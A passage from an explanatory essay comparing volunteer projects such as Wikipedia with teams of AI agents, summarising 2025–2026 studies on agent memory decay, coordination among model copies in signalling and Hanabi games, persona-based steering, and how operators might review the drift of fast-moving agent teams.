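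Volunteers choose work they care about or need themselves. A bug-hunting agent has no such need, so the faults it finds depend on its training and the objective the maintainer gives it. The product could drift away from what users want, though nobody has yet compared the issues agents report with what users request.

### How agents differ from people

Researchers have tested some of the differences between human and AI teams, but others are only plausible guesses. The table separates the two.

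| | Human projects | Teams of AI agents | Evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Newcomers learn from people who stay | Every agent may start without memories | Small experiments |
| Diversity | Members differ in views and knowledge | Often copies of one model | Tested in games, but only a guess for long projects |
| Obedience | Volunteers can ignore requests | One sentence can change what every copy does | Experiments |
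| Leaving | Members can quit or fork the project | The operator decides who works | Conjecture |
| Speed | Direction changes over years | Hundreds of changes in two weeks | Measured for work, conjecture for drift |

In Jones and Hauert's *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026), three agents worked for 100 cycles and forgot everything after each one, so turnover was complete. They could send messages and write to a shared store, but letters and digits in old text gradually turned into wrong characters, and the system deleted anything older than about 16 cycles. Their only instructions were to be curious and creative, to "explore and play", and to continue their work.

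The agents invented names and places, and some of these lasted for nearly the whole run. Jones and Hauert looked for terms that appeared in only one of their ten runs, lasted at least 20 cycles and never disappeared for more than ten. Since no text survived that long, agents must have kept copying the terms into new text before the old text decayed. Agents in different runs also developed different habits. In some runs, they kept adding to a few long texts. In others, they wrote fresh summaries each cycle, or created hundreds of labelled entries that they often never read again.

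Wikipedia's early rules also outlasted most of their authors, and this experiment suggests that a direction can persist even if no member remembers how it began. The comparison is limited because an agent that forgets everything is still the same model with the same training, so its tastes don't change between cycles, whereas a new Wikipedia editor brings new ones. Jones and Hauert didn't test a store without decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the behaviour. In the larger simulated populations of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built institutions and reused artifacts when scarce resources, limited abilities and shared records reinforced each other.

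### Copies and strangers

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that copies of one model often fail to coordinate, even though they might be expected to predict each other. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal.

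Removing the wall gives a certain 5 points. If *p* is the chance that Alice and Bob read the lamp the same way, signalling gives an average of

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. Strangers have no reason to expect better than 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the lit lamp to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each described its own choice as the usual or natural one.

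GPT-5.2 did worse when it learned that its partner was a copy of itself. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned on the lamp regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. In other games with no communication, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies often coordinated well in pairs but much less reliably in larger teams.

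Newer models work better with unfamiliar partners. Chirra and colleagues gave models up to two hours to write a program that played a cooperative game, which they could test only by having it play with itself. Programs written by different companies' models then worked well together, and the best combination was usually Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Weaker models did less well. The agents could test and revise their strategies, so the improvement did not come from the newer models alone.

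In both studies, written rules helped agents that hadn't worked together before. Hayler and colleagues added a short warning against signals that depend on an arbitrary convention, and agents then consistently removed the wall. The warning also made them too cautious in games where partners could have developed a convention as they played. Chirra and colleagues used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which experienced players agree on what their hints mean. Fable's programs averaged 14.87 with an unfamiliar bot that follows these conventions. After Fable received the conventions in writing, its programs averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. Wikipedia's policy pages similarly give written conventions to editors who have never met.

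Besides helping with coordination, diversity helps a group catch mistakes, because people with different knowledge notice different things. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, and 20% when they always miss the same ones. Copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. On the security tool, agents found most of the known errors in other agents' fixes, so they don't always miss the same errors. But that count leaves out errors that every agent missed, unless a person happened to find them.

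### One sentence for every agent

Operators can steer agents with instructions far more directly than anyone can steer volunteers. The six words about checking the workspace again determined whether Astra's agents found each other's results.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested steering in a guessing game. Each agent picks a number without seeing the others' choices, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and don't know the size of the group. Suppose ten agents have a target of 270 and all pick 25. The total, 250, is too low. If they all add 5, the total is 300, which is too high. If they all then subtract 5, they are back at 250. They can avoid this back-and-forth by reacting differently from one another.

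Riedl gave some groups only the rules of the game. In other groups, each agent also got a persona with a job, personality and values, which made the agents consistently different from each other. A third set of groups got personas and an instruction to "think about what other agents might do". Only these groups combined stable differences with guesses that complemented each other in working toward the target. The main experiments used GPT-4.1, an older model, and Riedl did not try to show that a group would beat a single agent. In preliminary games, each additional member reduced a group's odds of winning by about 8%.

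Instructions can also have unexpected effects. "Check your workspace again" reads like ordinary advice to be careful, but it can lead agents to use other agents' work. Jones and Hauert found that a prompt that mentioned research tended to produce project management and imitation academic papers instead of stories. When every agent gets the same instruction, bad wording affects the whole team at once, while a badly worded Wikipedia guideline spreads only as editors read it and decide to follow it. An operator would do well to test a new instruction on a few agents first.

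### No one to walk out

Most of the Spanish Wikipedians left in protest in 2002, which a team of agents cannot do. Agents can decline to take part, and in Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment some ignored the note in the shared folder because they judged it irrelevant or untrustworthy. But an operator can easily replace an agent that stays silent. If human projects change course partly for fear of losing people, teams of agents lack that check. This is conjecture, because no study has given agents a way to leave a long project.

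For the same reason, a team of agents probably wouldn't change gradually as members left, as English Wikipedia did. But replacing the model could have a similar effect much faster. If an operator switches 30 agents to a new model overnight, the team may stop objecting to things it tended to object to before. The code and written rules would stay the same, but the agents might apply the rules differently. Operators could check for this by having both models review the same hundred old patches and comparing their decisions.

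Because agents work so fast, people also have less time to notice drift than Wikipedia's editors had. At 35 merged patches a day, a team of agents would make almost 13,000 changes between one yearly review and the next. A review every 500 changes would come about every two weeks. At each review, a person, or a fixed set of tests outside the agents' control, would need to compare the product and its checks with the versions from the previous review.
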